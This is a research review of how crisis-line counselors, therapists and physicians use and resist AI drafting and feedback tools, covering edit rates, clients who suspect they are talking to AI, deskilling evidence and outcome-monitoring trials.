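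Counselors removed a question in 55.0% of the edited messages and reworded one in 25.7%. They removed expressions of empathy in 33.5% and added some in only 7.5%. (Dividing the printed counts by 27,778 gives slightly lower shares, such as 53.5% for removed questions.) In one example, the counselor kept two sympathetic sentences and deleted "What would you like to focus on or talk about next?"

Some of the observed counselors cut early questions from the suggestions so that the client could lead. In motivational interviewing, this leaves a reflection with no question after it, which is often an improvement. But some of the deleted questions could have been about suicide. Nobody reports how many of the 14,856 deleted questions concerned safety, or whether the counselors asked them later.

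Counselors cut empathetic phrasing from the suggestions even though it was the benefit that survey respondents volunteered most often. The reason is probably repetition, since a kind sentence such as "I can only imagine how overwhelming this must be" sounds mechanical by the fourth message. A hurried counselor might also cut the sympathy to get to the point. GPT-4.1 sorted the edits by what had changed, so its labels don't show whether a cut came from good judgment or haste.

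Heavy editing suggests that counselors read the drafts, but they may still have relied too much on the ones they sent unchanged. Nobody assessed whether those drafts were good enough to send. There is some reason for concern, since 85% of interviewees described turning to the copilot when they felt overloaded, and an overloaded counselor can easily overlook what is missing from a fluent draft.

The newest counselors trusted the copilot less than the most experienced ones did. Only 9 of the 20 with under six months' experience agreed that it helped keep clients safe, compared with 6 of the 7 with more than three years. One of the newer counselors, who took one chat at a time, preferred to give a high-risk client full attention and write the reply without the copilot. Among all respondents, 19.6% named suicide and self-harm as the cases where the copilot helped most, and 14.3% named them as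 the cases where it helped least.

### Clients who ask whether they are talking to a machine

By the study's loose count, 70% of interviewees used the copilot less after clients questioned whether they were an AI. Clients also ask this when no AI is involved. *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 75,777 of the same line's conversations from May 2024 to March 2025, all conducted by counselors without AI assistance. Clients suspected AI in 1,157 of them, or 1.5%. The share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025, or about one conversation in 38.

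These figures leave out clients who wondered but didn't say so. Some of the clients counted may have been reacting to the automated messages that open many chats, and Shah and colleagues can't rule out that a few counselors secretly used a chatbot.

The suspicion usually arose in the first half of the conversation. The most common triggers were questions the counselor hadn't answered (17.9%), repetitive replies (14.6%), impersonal ones (12.5%) and slow ones (8.5%). A tired person working from a script in several chats at once can produce all of these. A copilot might speed up replies, but its users complained most about repetition. Counselors in the interviews instead blamed instant replies, perfect grammar and formal phrasing.

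In 975 of the suspicious conversations, the counselor responded to the doubt with reassurance, for example by saying they were human. Afterward, 54.8% of these clients seemed less suspicious and another 27.6% moved on, so the matter was settled in about 82% of cases. In the other 182 conversations, the counselor returned to the client's problem without addressing the doubt. Only 47.8% of those clients moved on. The rest pressed the question, became frustrated or left.

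The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of reassurance, because counselors may be more likely to dodge the question when a client is already hostile. The same model also labeled both the counselor's answer and the client's reaction. Still, answering takes one sentence, and a client in crisis can reasonably expect to know who they are talking to.

"I assure you; this is not ai!" was true in the conversations Shah and colleagues studied, but a counselor whose last message came from a copilot can't honestly say it. She could say, "I'm a person, and I sometimes use software to help me word my replies," but nobody has tested how clients in crisis respond to that. Of the 1,157 clients who suspected they were talking to an AI, 250 said outright that they wanted a human and two that they wanted an AI. Most of the others stated no preference.

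Pham and colleagues suggest that a helpline could send clients who are willing to talk to AI to a fully automated counselor, so that human counselors have fewer chats and more time for each. They present this as an open question, and it may help people who would otherwise wait. But 30% of their interviewees voiced fears of being replaced, and the proposal would make those fears seem reasonable to counselors who read it.

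### Whose words they are

Authenticity depends partly on whether the person or the AI writes the first draft. In *PeerPen*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to answer real posts from online mental health communities in a mock-up of Reddit. One function of their tool drafted a whole reply, and another suggested changes to a reply the participant had already written.

Participants who wrote first and revised afterward tended to describe a collaboration, which one called "about a 50-50 effort". Two who worked from the software's text felt they were cleaning up after it. One said that the result would feel like "cheating the system" however good it was. There were too few participants to measure the effect, but an experiment on another kind of sensitive writing had similar results. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), people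 wrote replies to objectionable posts. All three forms of AI help made writers feel that the tone was less their own, but only unguided co-writing with AI also made the message seem less true to their thoughts.

The Indian copilot shows counselors a draft before they write their own reply, and on this evidence that order is the most likely to make them feel like proofreaders. When comments come after the counselor has replied, as in CARE, she makes the first attempt herself, but Louie and colleagues found that some trainees still feared losing their own voice. Several also thought the suggested replies were too long for a live chat.

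A participant in the PeerPen study raised the deeper objection that, when she can produce a reply so easily, she no longer has to ask herself how she would want to be treated in the other person's place. A live suggestion tool saves wasted effort, such as searching for a word at three in the morning, but it also removes some of the attention the client came for. Software can't distinguish between these two kinds of effort, and a counselor under pressure may not be able to either.

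Kim and colleagues' participants also expected that once people knew such tools existed, they would doubt every supportive message, even those a person had written alone. The researchers call this "authorship spillover". Their participants were only predicting it, but the human counselors in India already faced something similar, presumably because their clients had encountered chatbots elsewhere. Clients may therefore not notice when a counselor refuses the copilot to stay authentic.

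### Suggestions that leave the writing to the counselor

The Dutch suicide-prevention line 113 tried a tool that showed counselors replies from past chats rather than writing new ones. On request, it searched 3,816 chats that help seekers had rated well and showed five replies that counselors had given in similar situations. It blocked copying and pasting, so counselors had to retype or rephrase any reply they wanted to use. According to CWI's *How AI can improve 113 Suicide Prevention's counselling services*, most staff asked beforehand preferred real conversations by real helpers to more tailored AI help of unknown origin.

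*Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system*, by Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues, reports a randomized trial in which 27 counselors had the tool and 21 worked without it. After each shift, counselors rated from 1 to 10 how well they had handled difficult situations. The average was 7.5 with the tool and 7.9 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was too small to be conclusive. The researchers had planned for 74 participants, and 25 of the first 40 volunteers never completed a questionnaire.

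In the logs, counselors consulted the tool 152 times, not counting greetings and goodbyes. The researchers judged the timing wrong in 88 of those cases, often because the counselor had already replied. In the other 64, the tool offered something usable 53 times. Of those 53 cases, counselors adopted a suggestion in 15, used parts of one in 21 and wrote something else in 17.

Salmi and colleagues suspect that counselors consulted the tool late because they lacked skill with it or didn't trust it yet. They may be right, but looking at the suggestions after replying is also a good way to learn. The counselor sends the client a reply in her own words, then sees what others said. Treating this as incorrect use of the tool may discourage the habit that best protects her skill.

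In *CAIA in Practice*, German researchers Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues (2026) went further and separated the advice from the reply. They tested AI functions that sit in panels beside an email exchange. Most extract facts, such as what the client wants or who belongs to the family. Two others interpret the case. One proposes hypotheses about relationships, and the other suggests methods for the next reply. Over four weeks, 34 professional counselors corresponded with 13 trained students who played clients. The counselors could write comments in a notes panel.

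| Function | Share of panel openings | Positive comments | Negative comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested methods | 16.8% | 8 | 5 |
| Hypotheses | 15.8% | 3 | 7 |
| History of the exchange | 15.0% | 5 | 1 |
| Client's goals | 13.1% | 5 | 4 |
| Client's current situation | 12.7% | 3 | 2 |
| Diagram of the client's relationships | 11.7% | 1 | 14 |

Counselors had at least one panel open during 53% of their typing sessions. The two interpretive functions were open in 26% of sessions and the fact-finding ones in 18%, and the notes panel accounted for most of the rest. Counselors may not have been reading the open panels, and they had been told to explore the tool, but they still seem to have wanted ideas more than summaries while they wrote.

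Counselors criticized the relationship diagram most, because it gave people the wrong roles and showed the same institution twice. They can find those errors by rereading the email, but rereading won't show whether a hypothesis about why a daughter avoids her mother is right. Counselors called some hypotheses "superficial" but kept opening them, which Steigerwald and colleagues take as a sign that the function stimulates reflection. It could be, but by that reasoning both praise and criticism would count as success. A more worrying possibility is that counselors may have relied most on the advice whose mistakes were hardest to see.

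The study used a small open model from 2025. A current model would probably get the family right, but it would not make a hypothesis any easier to verify. Email also gives the counselor hours to think, so these results may not apply to a crisis chat.

### Whether counselors lose skill

In the Indian survey, 39 of 56 respondents agreed that the copilot had improved their counseling skills. In the interviews, 11 of 20 participants worried about losing skills. One feared that relying on the copilot's drafts would leave them unprepared for a move to phone calls, where they would have to find their own words.

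Both groups could be right, because a counselor can pick up good phrases from drafts while getting less practice at writing her own. Their answers don't measure skill, and no published study appears to have tested how well counselors work without a live suggestion tool after months of using one.

Doctors have tested for skill loss directly in colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The first study, by Budzyń and colleagues, caused alarm. According to Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), it covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced the software in late 2021. It compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after, when the same centers were using it for other patients. A larger Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling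 effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors before they had the software, while they had it and after it was removed.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure: share of examinations finding at least one | Adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) | Polyp of 5 mm or more | Polyp of 5 mm or more |
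| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | Not part of the comparison | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after exposure | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors' detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI exposure caused the drop, doctors with an average of 28 years' experience lost a fifth of their detection rate within months. But the patients examined before and after the exposure differed in sex and sedation, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change.

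The trial detected no change in the Norwegian doctors' skill. The apparent gain among inexperienced doctors vanished once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors, three of whom performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. The odds of finding a growth were 0.69 times as high as before in Poland (0.53 to 0.89) and 0.93 times as high among Norway's experienced doctors (0.76 to 1.12). These intervals overlap, and a modest loss is compatible with both, so the two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. However, they counted different growths, and only the Polish estimate adjusts for differences between patients.

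A third study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), even found that trainees who had learned with AI did better later, but it followed only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence can't establish how large or lasting any such harm is. That seems right for colonoscopy, and there is even more reason for caution in applying the colonoscopy figures to counseling.

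Skill loss could be worse for counselors than for doctors who use polyp-detection software. Those doctors still steer the instrument and examine the bowel themselves, while a copilot drafts the counselor's replies, which is the skill at risk. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment that is closer to using a copilot, though far from counseling. Participants solved 12 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant did better at first, but after the researchers took it away, they solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had worked alone. This happened within a single session, so it reflects a lack of practice and less willingness to try more than the decay of an established skill.

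Coaching software, by contrast, seems to build skill. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), participants wrote their own messages to someone with a problem, and an AI coach commented on them. The coach recommended validating the other person's feelings in about a third of its comments and holding back on advice in a quarter. Afterward, participants used more of the recommended strategies in messages they wrote themselves. A crisis line could similarly let counselors write first and have the software flag only what they may have missed, such as an unanswered question or a hint of suicidal thoughts. Counselors would lose some of the speed that made the copilot popular.

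A helpline with a year of copilot logs could find out whether its counselors are losing skill. It could ask volunteers to work without drafts in randomly chosen weeks, then compare those chats with their own from before the copilot and with chats by colleagues who never used it. To score the chats, it could adapt the method in *Adapting from Downturns* (2026), which used a language model to rate how well crisis conversations ended and track counselors' development over their careers. When one author compared 50 pairs of conversations, he or she agreed with the model about which ended better in 47. The scores in each pair differed by at least two points, so the method may miss a slight decline in any one counselor, but such a decline should still show up across the thousands of conversations a large helpline handles.

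## Feedback tools in therapy clinics: use and effect on clients

Therapists neglected feedback long before software could score their sessions. For about two decades, researchers have urged them to use outcome monitoring, in which clients regularly fill in short questionnaires about their symptoms and the therapist sees the results. One common questionnaire, the PHQ-9, has nine questions about depression, takes two or three minutes and gives a score from 0 to 27. Outcome monitoring doesn't require AI or recording, and it doesn't grade the therapist's empathy. If therapists avoid it anyway, part of their resistance to AI feedback probably has little to do with AI.

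### Why therapists neglect a tool they like

Outcome monitoring has small benefits for clients. Azizian Kia, Wittkampf and colleagues (2024), in *Motives of Therapists for Using Routine Outcome Monitoring (ROM)*, cite meta-analyses in which it reduced symptoms and dropout, particularly among clients who weren't making the expected progress. They also cite surveys in which 12 to 14% of North American therapists used it, compared with 69% in Australia.

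To find out why the use of feedback tools is so patchy, researchers interviewed 23 psychologists at a large Dutch mental health organization. Thirteen explained why they did or didn't use outcome monitoring, and the other ten described how they used it. Dutch psychotherapy clinics have to monitor outcomes, and this organization's software usually sent clients the questionnaires automatically. Six of the 13 still counted as non-users, because they used questionnaires only at the start or end of treatment and didn't discuss the results with clients.

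Twelve of the 13 had a positive attitude to outcome monitoring. The other, a non-user, disliked working with scores and thought frequent questionnaires burdened clients, but still saw some value in them. Users and non-users differed little in attitude, but they did differ in workload and knowledge. Almost all the non-users were under heavy pressure and gave the questionnaires low priority. Most users knew of the research behind outcome monitoring, while no non-user mentioned it. Most non-users also thought monitoring wasn't worth the effort in treatments of up to 12 sessions. They were probably mistaken, since earlier research had found it most useful in the first few months of therapy.

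The interviews may understate hostility to feedback tools. At first, almost all the volunteers were people who used the tools, so the researchers had to seek out non-users. Of the 60 psychologists who answered the recruitment questionnaire, 14 declined to take part, and the strongest opponents may have been among them.

Even the psychologists who discussed scores with their clients rarely changed the treatment plan in response. When a client wasn't improving, they mostly looked for a cause in the client's life and less often asked whether the treatment or their own approach was at fault. Azizian Kia and colleagues suspect that the organization's insistence on treatment guidelines left little room to change treatment plans.

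### How much of the resistance is to feedback of any kind

Suppose a clinic introduces AI reports and 70% of its therapists ignore them. In surveys, about 87% of North American therapists don't use outcome monitoring, so if the clinic is there, the AI may have added nothing to their usual reluctance. In Australia, 31% don't use it, so as a rough estimate AI could account for up to 39 of the 70 percentage points. A clinic can't tell how much of the resistance is to AI unless it knows how its staff treated earlier kinds of feedback.

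Unlike questionnaires, AI reports require no extra work from clients, which should make them easier to accept. But AI feedback can hurt more, because it rates the therapist, for example on empathy, rather than the client's symptoms. It also usually requires recording the session.

Therapists in earlier studies feared that outcome monitoring would make therapy impersonal, take up session time and let employers evaluate them. Counselors have raised similar worries about AI tools. Much of their resistance is probably to feedback in general, although no study appears to have measured resistance to both AI feedback and other feedback in the same people.

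### Whether therapists' attitudes change the effect

Therapists who resent feedback may gain nothing from it, even if they read it. In a Dutch trial published in 2012, Kim de Jong and colleagues randomly assigned 413 clients to treatment with or without outcome feedback to the therapist. Feedback made no difference overall, but it helped clients who weren't making the expected progress, only when their therapists used it. The effect also depended on how committed therapists were to using the feedback, how confident they were in their abilities, and how much they preferred their own judgment to outside information.

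Wolfgang Lutz and colleagues at the University of Trier designed a trial of decision support with three groups. According to the protocol, *Randomized controlled trial to evaluate the effects of personalized prediction*, one group had symptom feedback, a second also had computer predictions before treatment and tools for adapting the treatment, and a control group only filled in the questionnaires. The protocol lists therapists' attitudes to the system and their use of it among the factors that might change its effect.

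In results the Trier team published in 2022, clients did somewhat better if their therapist's early approach matched the computer's recommendation. Attitudes to the system and confidence in using it also affected how much the feedback helped. But therapists chose whether to follow the advice, so the clients who received the recommended treatment may have been easier to help than the others.

Therapists and patients can like a feedback tool that doesn't work, so clinics can't judge one by satisfaction alone. *Renewed Feedback-Informed Group Treatment for Patients with Anxiety and Depressive Disorders* describes a redesigned feedback tool for group therapy that 66% of therapists and 71% of patients wanted to keep using. Patients found it more useful than the old version. Yet their depression improved less than that of patients in groups without feedback, although they felt closer to their group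 and more engaged.

Kaiser, Schmutzhart and Laireiter (2018) surveyed 111 therapists and trainees for *Attitudes of Austrian Psychotherapists Towards Process and Outcome Monitoring* and found that those who already knew about monitoring or had used it viewed it more favorably. Using a system may improve people's opinion of it, or people who already like the idea may be more likely to try it.

### What community therapists wanted from automated scores

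In *Knowledge and Attitudes toward an Artificial Intelligence-Based Fidelity Measurement*, Creed, Oziel and colleagues (2020) tried to learn in advance what would make therapists use automated scores. They held focus groups with 18 therapists and 12 clinical leaders from community programs that offered cognitive behavioral therapy. Participants first described how supervision worked, then discussed a tool that scores fidelity.

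In supervision, counselors and supervisors talked about clients, self-care and paperwork, sometimes in scheduled meetings and sometimes spontaneously. They could discuss all of these without listening to a session. A fidelity score would therefore add a new subject to already full meetings, and supervisors would have to drop something or find more time.

Participants thought the tool would be useful for supervision, training and professional growth. They wanted it to label the techniques a therapist had used and to show which moments in a session had produced a score. They also liked the idea that a supervisor could comment remotely on a particular passage whenever she had time. They doubted that software could judge rapport, cultural differences or body language, and they worried about privacy and how low scores would affect a therapist's confidence.

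Participants already viewed the tool positively before the focus groups, and surveys showed that their views improved after they heard about it. Their ratings of how acceptable and appropriate it was rose by a statistically significant amount. Feasibility ratings also rose, but Creed and colleagues don't list that increase as significant. This makes sense, because a demonstration can show people that a tool is sensible without giving them more time to use it. Participants had also just heard from people who wanted the tool to succeed, including several with ties to Lyssn.

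### An AI platform at a Missouri clinic

*Effects of an Artificial Intelligence Platform for Behavioral Interventions* (Sadeh-Sharvit, 2023) reports a trial of an Eleos Health platform that went into daily use. The platform transcribes sessions and shows therapists which cognitive behavioral techniques they used and who spoke more. It also graphs clients' questionnaire scores and drafts the progress note. Of 72 clients invited at a community clinic in Missouri, 47 agreed to take part. The trial assigned 23 to therapists with the platform and 24 to usual care, and followed them for the first two months of therapy.

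The table shows average scores for depression (0 to 27) and anxiety (0 to 21), with higher scores meaning worse symptoms.

| | Start | 1 month | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, AI platform | 9.10 | 7.80 | 6.00 |
| Depression, usual care | 8.38 | 5.89 | 6.70 |
| Anxiety, AI platform | 8.30 | 6.60 | 5.88 |
| Anxiety, usual care | 7.63 | 5.89 | 7.00 |

Sadeh-Sharvit concludes that therapy was more effective with the platform, since depression fell by 34% with it and 20% without it, and anxiety fell by 29% with it and 8% without it. But the difference in change between the groups wasn't statistically significant for depression or anxiety. After one month, the usual-care clients had lower scores than the platform group, though their depression and anxiety scores for that month have identical means and standard deviations, which suggests a copying error. Only 16 clients in each group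 provided outcomes, so about a third of the sample is missing, although nobody formally withdrew.

The bigger flaw is that the 14 therapists could choose which group to join. Those who liked technology or were better organized may have picked the platform. That could also explain why clients in the platform group attended 5.2 sessions on average and the others 3.1, the most striking result. Only six therapists used the platform, so one or two whom clients especially liked could account for much of the difference.

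Therapists with the platform submitted their notes an average of 14 hours after a session, compared with 69 hours for those without it. Earlier notes are convenient for a clinic, but the trial didn't measure whether they took less time to write. One therapist said the platform left more time for the client, and another felt "more aware of my use of CBT".

Two of the trial's authors work for Eleos. The trial's results can't show that AI feedback helps clients, though they are no reason to reject the platform. Even a clear benefit could have come from the automatic notes or the questionnaires, and the trial doesn't report how often therapists looked at the feedback on their technique.

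### Predictions for online therapists in the NHS

*Incorporating a deep-learning client outcome prediction tool as feedback* (Hisler, Young and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial of software that predicts whether a client will improve. The trial involved a service in Berkshire, England, whose practitioners support clients through an online course of cognitive behavioral therapy. Every 10 to 14 days, the practitioner reviews a client's progress and usually sends a short written message.

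Once a client has completed three questionnaires, the software estimates the client's chance of reliable improvement by the end of treatment. Reliable improvement means a drop of at least 6 points on the depression scale or 4 on the anxiety scale. The practitioner sees one of five ratings, from "very unlikely to improve" to "very likely to improve", which the software updates after each new questionnaire. In earlier tests, the model's predictions were correct about 84% of the time.

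Of the 74 practitioners at the service, 55 agreed to take part, and the results cover 51 practitioners and 2,394 clients. The trial randomly assigned practitioners to see or not see the software's predictions of whether clients would improve. Clients whose practitioners saw the predictions did no better overall, although they completed more activities and visited more pages of the course. Among clients predicted not to improve, those whose practitioners saw the prediction were more likely to improve reliably on depression. The trial found no such benefit for anxiety.

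The depression result comes from a secondary analysis and needs to be confirmed in another trial, but it is plausible because ordinary outcome monitoring also mainly helps clients who are doing badly. A practitioner who already expects a client to recover learns little from a prediction that the client will.

Practitioners found the tool acceptable and said it made them examine and discuss their cases more. Here too, the developer tested its own product, since Hisler works for Amwell, which owns the online program. But the company published a mostly negative result, which makes the study more credible.

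The predictions were about clients' progress rather than practitioners' skill, which probably made them easier to accept. The software also used questionnaires that clients were already filling in, so practitioners didn't need to record anything or ask for permission.

### Nine therapists and the clients who said no

In *The feasibility and acceptability of automated feedback and deliberate practice*, Malins, Figueredo and colleagues gave nine NHS therapists in Nottinghamshire and Lincolnshire software that predicts from a recorded session whether the client is likely to improve. The therapists used the predictions to find weaknesses in their own work, then practiced those skills away from clients. The program took 32 hours over ten weeks in the spring and early summer of 2024.

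By the end, the therapists found the program more acceptable and credible than at the start, and their measured skills had improved a great deal. Their ratings of its feasibility also rose, but not significantly. Creed's focus groups showed the same pattern, though both samples were too small to rule out a real increase.

Malins and colleagues compared the 79 clients the therapists saw during the program with 97 they had seen in the ten weeks before. The share who improved reliably rose from 58% to 61% for depression and from 65% to 75% for anxiety, but neither change was statistically significant. If all the clients counted toward these percentages, the margin of error on the ten-point rise for anxiety is about 13 points either way. The study also had no separate comparison group, so a different mix of clients could have produced the change.

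The study provides even less evidence about AI, because few clients let the software analyze their sessions. According to the summary in the Health Research Authority's *Automated Feedback on Psychological Therapies*, many had concerns about AI and about trusting the system. The therapists' gains in skill therefore probably came mostly from 32 hours of practice and supervision. *Deliberate practice training approach could improve effectiveness of psychological therapy* (2026), an announcement from the study's funder, NIHR ARC East Midlands, highlights that the software was around 90% accurate in spotting sessions that were off track, but it leaves out the clients' refusals. Those refusals matter because even accurate software is of no use if clients won't let it analyze their sessions.

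Researchers studying counselors' resistance can easily miss clients' refusals, because a clinic's records show an unused tool whether the counselor or the client refused it. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians* (2026) reports that some clients in Australia also refused AI during sessions over privacy, and that clinicians themselves were unsure what happened to the information. In focus groups by Cecil and colleagues, therapists said they needed to understand a technology before they could recommend it or answer patients' questions. Teaching therapists how a tool stores and uses recordings may therefore increase its use more than another demonstration of its scores. If clients understand the tool and still refuse it, the clinic has to accept their decision.

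### Project AFFECT

Project AFFECT, run by the University of Pennsylvania and Lyssn, is the most direct test of whether AI scores on therapists' skill help their clients. *Enhancing the quality of cognitive behavioral therapy in community mental health* (Creed, Salama and colleagues, 2022) sets out the plan. Philadelphia already trains community therapists in cognitive behavioral therapy, and the share who are competent rises from 2% to about 80%. But human scoring costs $100 to $125 per session, more than a clinic earns from the session. It also stops six months after the training workshops, and skills then tend to fade.

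The trial planned to include five clinics, 50 therapists and at least 1,875 clients. All five clinics began by recording and sharing sessions without any AI features. Every two months, a researcher was to draw an envelope with the name of the next clinic to receive transcripts and scores. In this stepped-wedge design, every clinic eventually gets the tool, and those still waiting serve as a comparison. Because clinics recorded sessions from the start, the trial can separate the effect of AI feedback from the effect of being recorded.

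This trial's measure of therapists' skill has the same weakness as the CARE trial's, because therapists might learn to say what the scoring software rewards. The trial also records clients' symptoms and dropout rates, which don't have that problem. If skill scores rose but clients did no better, that would be a strong warning against relying on the scores.

No results from the trial appear to have been published by early December 2026. The study ran from March 2023 to January 31, 2026, according to a copy of its registration on Syfrah, a website that tracks clinical trials. CenterWatch's *AI-Based Fidelity Feedback to Enhance CBT* also lists it as completed.

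Syfrah lists an enrollment of 449 and labels it a target. If 449 is instead the final count, which may include therapists and supervisors, the trial reached less than a quarter of the clients it had planned for. Client refusals, staff turnover or an overly optimistic plan could explain such a shortfall. A smaller trial could easily miss a modest benefit, so a finding of no significant effect would not prove that the feedback is useless.

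The Kenyan program is also at an early stage. Lilan and colleagues randomly assigned 34 group leaders to supervision with AI reports and 13 to ordinary supervision, but their pilot tested only the transcripts and the ratings. A larger trial is meant to test whether the leaders' skills and the students' mental health are at least as good when supervisors use the reports as under ordinary supervision.

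### What the clinic has to provide

The Dutch organization offered its psychologists online training, an intranet page and a department that answered questions, but the psychologists still had to search the web to find out what a score meant. One complained that it took three or four clicks to see a result, and others wanted the system to notify them when something needed attention. These obstacles are small, but therapists have to deal with all of them in the few minutes between clients.

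Management made matters worse by focusing on how many clients had completed the questionnaires and on the money at stake if too few did. Non-users found this demotivating. "I would prefer for management to try to motivate and inspire me," one therapist said. Counting completed forms also rewards clinics for collecting answers even if nobody reads them. Counting recorded sessions would have the same problem.

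A supervisor who asks about the scores gives the therapist a reason to read them. One user in the Dutch study picked up the habit at a previous workplace, where somebody followed up with therapists who hadn't done it. At the Dutch organization, supervisors seldom discussed scores except when a client was stuck or getting worse. *The Use of Routine Outcome Monitoring in Clinical Supervision*, a 2026 review, notes that feedback works best when therapists have training, a supportive workplace and a knowledgeable supervisor to discuss it with.

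*The association of transformer-based sentiment analysis with symptom distress and deterioration* describes a training clinic where therapists must look at each client's latest scores before every session and learn how to discuss them. The therapists spend three hours a week in supervision and two in a seminar. Their supervisors, who all have at least five years' experience, record the supervision sessions and meet weekly to review the footage. The clinic shows how much human work can go into using a simple questionnaire, though few community clinics could afford this.

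Supervisors matter even more when different kinds of feedback conflict. A client may be getting worse while the AI rates the therapist's fidelity as excellent. The fidelity score is then a reason to carry on, but the client's symptom score is a reason to try something else. A therapist in an organization that insists on its protocols will probably carry on, as the Dutch psychologists mostly did, unless someone with authority tells her that she may depart from the method.

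Clinics also have to fit feedback into their existing supervision. A supervisor could begin each meeting with one passage the software flagged and one client whose scores have worsened, leaving the rest of the hour for the usual topics. This would use only part of what the software offers, but it would give most therapists more feedback than they get now. Better software won't remove every barrier. Marriott, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Fidelity Monitoring Practices in Community Behavioral Health Care*, found obstacles to monitoring fidelity among clinicians, within agencies and in the wider system, and recommend working on all three levels.

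### Refusing and having no time

"I don't have time" can be a fact or a polite refusal. The Dutch interviews help to tell which, because psychologists there said how long they needed to prepare, from under five minutes to 20. The organization sent out questionnaires anywhere from weekly to every six weeks, depending on the form. For a therapist with 20 clients, the preparation would take:

| Schedule | Reviews per week | At 5 minutes each | At 20 minutes each |
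|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Every six weeks | About 3 | 17 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes |

A therapist who says she can't spare nearly seven hours a week is right. If she says the same about 17 minutes, she may be overloaded, but she may also have decided that the scores aren't worth the time. Users at the same organization found the time, though Azizian Kia and colleagues don't report whether users' caseloads were as heavy as non-users'.

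The Nottingham program took therapists about three hours a week. Its funder says they found this feasible even with demanding workloads, but the nine in the study may have been unusually keen. For a clinic with 20 therapists, the same program would take 640 working hours. Unless managers reduce caseloads to make room for it, they are asking therapists to do it in their own time, and those who decline aren't resisting feedback.

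A clinic could test whether lack of time keeps therapists from reading their feedback reports by giving a randomly chosen half of them a protected hour each week, with no clients booked, and comparing how often the two groups open their reports. If the group with the extra hour opens many more, time was the main obstacle. If both groups leave the reports unopened, the clinic should ask why before it spends money on more free hours.

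Protected time helps therapists only with reading the reports. Therapists who read all the scores but don't believe them need evidence that the scores are accurate, and those whose supervisors won't let them depart from the protocol need permission to act on the scores.

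## Evidence from medicine, child welfare and teaching

Counseling clinics are only beginning to learn how their staff use AI feedback, but other professions have longer experience with similar tools. Hospitals have for decades used decision support, which is software that gives a professional a prediction or recommendation about a case. The child welfare agency in Pittsburgh has had a risk score since 2016. Researchers have run randomized trials of software that gives teachers feedback on how they talk to their students, which is the closest parallel to feedback on a counseling session.

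### Physicians use AI mostly for documents

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 American physicians in January and February 2026. It reports that more than 80% use AI at work, but that figure includes 9% who weren't sure what AI their practice offers. The share who named at least one use was 72%, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023.

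| Use of AI at work | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Most of these uses involve reading and writing. A physician can correct a bad sentence in a draft note in a few seconds, and the rest of the draft still saves typing. Far fewer physicians use AI for diagnosis, where a mistake is harder to spot and does more harm. Mental health practitioners in the survey by Cecil and colleagues ranked their intentions to use AI in much the same order. None of the seven uses in the table assesses the physician's own work, so a counselor who likes AI-written notes won't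 necessarily welcome an AI score of their own work.

Physicians worry more about other people losing skills to AI than about losing their own. In the survey, 70% were somewhat or very concerned about students and residents, 40% about their colleagues and 28% about themselves. The worry about students makes sense, because someone who starts out with AI may never learn to work without it. The gap between colleagues and themselves is harder to justify, since physicians are one another's colleagues. This gap resembles the optimism of the therapists who placed their own skills at the 80th percentile. Early-career physicians worried about their own skills more often (35%) than those with over 30 years in practice (21%). The colonoscopy studies haven't settled whether either group is right.

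When the AMA asked physicians what would help them adopt a tool, 88% said it was important that a trusted body had validated its safety and effectiveness and kept monitoring it. 86% wanted assurances about data privacy from their own practice and the vendor of its records system. Only 48% cared about a recommendation from leaders in their practice or specialty, and 44% about whether other physicians used the tool. Yet among the psychology students and trainees in Kleine's survey, the opinion of others was one of the strongest predictors of intention to use a tool. Established physicians may be more independent, but people also tend to underestimate how much their colleagues influence them. A clinic that asks its counselors what would persuade them may therefore get an incomplete answer.

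Physicians also wanted a designated channel for reporting problems with a tool, much like the right to dispute a score. Eighty-five percent wanted to be consulted about adopting AI or to be responsible for it. Seventy-one percent worried about patient privacy when a tool came from outside their institution, compared with 42% when the institution provided it.

### Alert overload

Clinicians have been less receptive to warnings than to drafts and summaries. Prescribing software checks each order and interrupts the physician if, for example, two drugs might interact or the patient has a recorded allergy. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Karen Nanji and colleagues reported an override rate of 53% for outpatients in 2014 and 73% for inpatients in 2018.

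Nanji's reviewers judged about 60% of the inpatient overrides appropriate, for instance because the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. At those rates, physicians would override 73 of every 100 alerts, 44 of them with good reason and 29 without.

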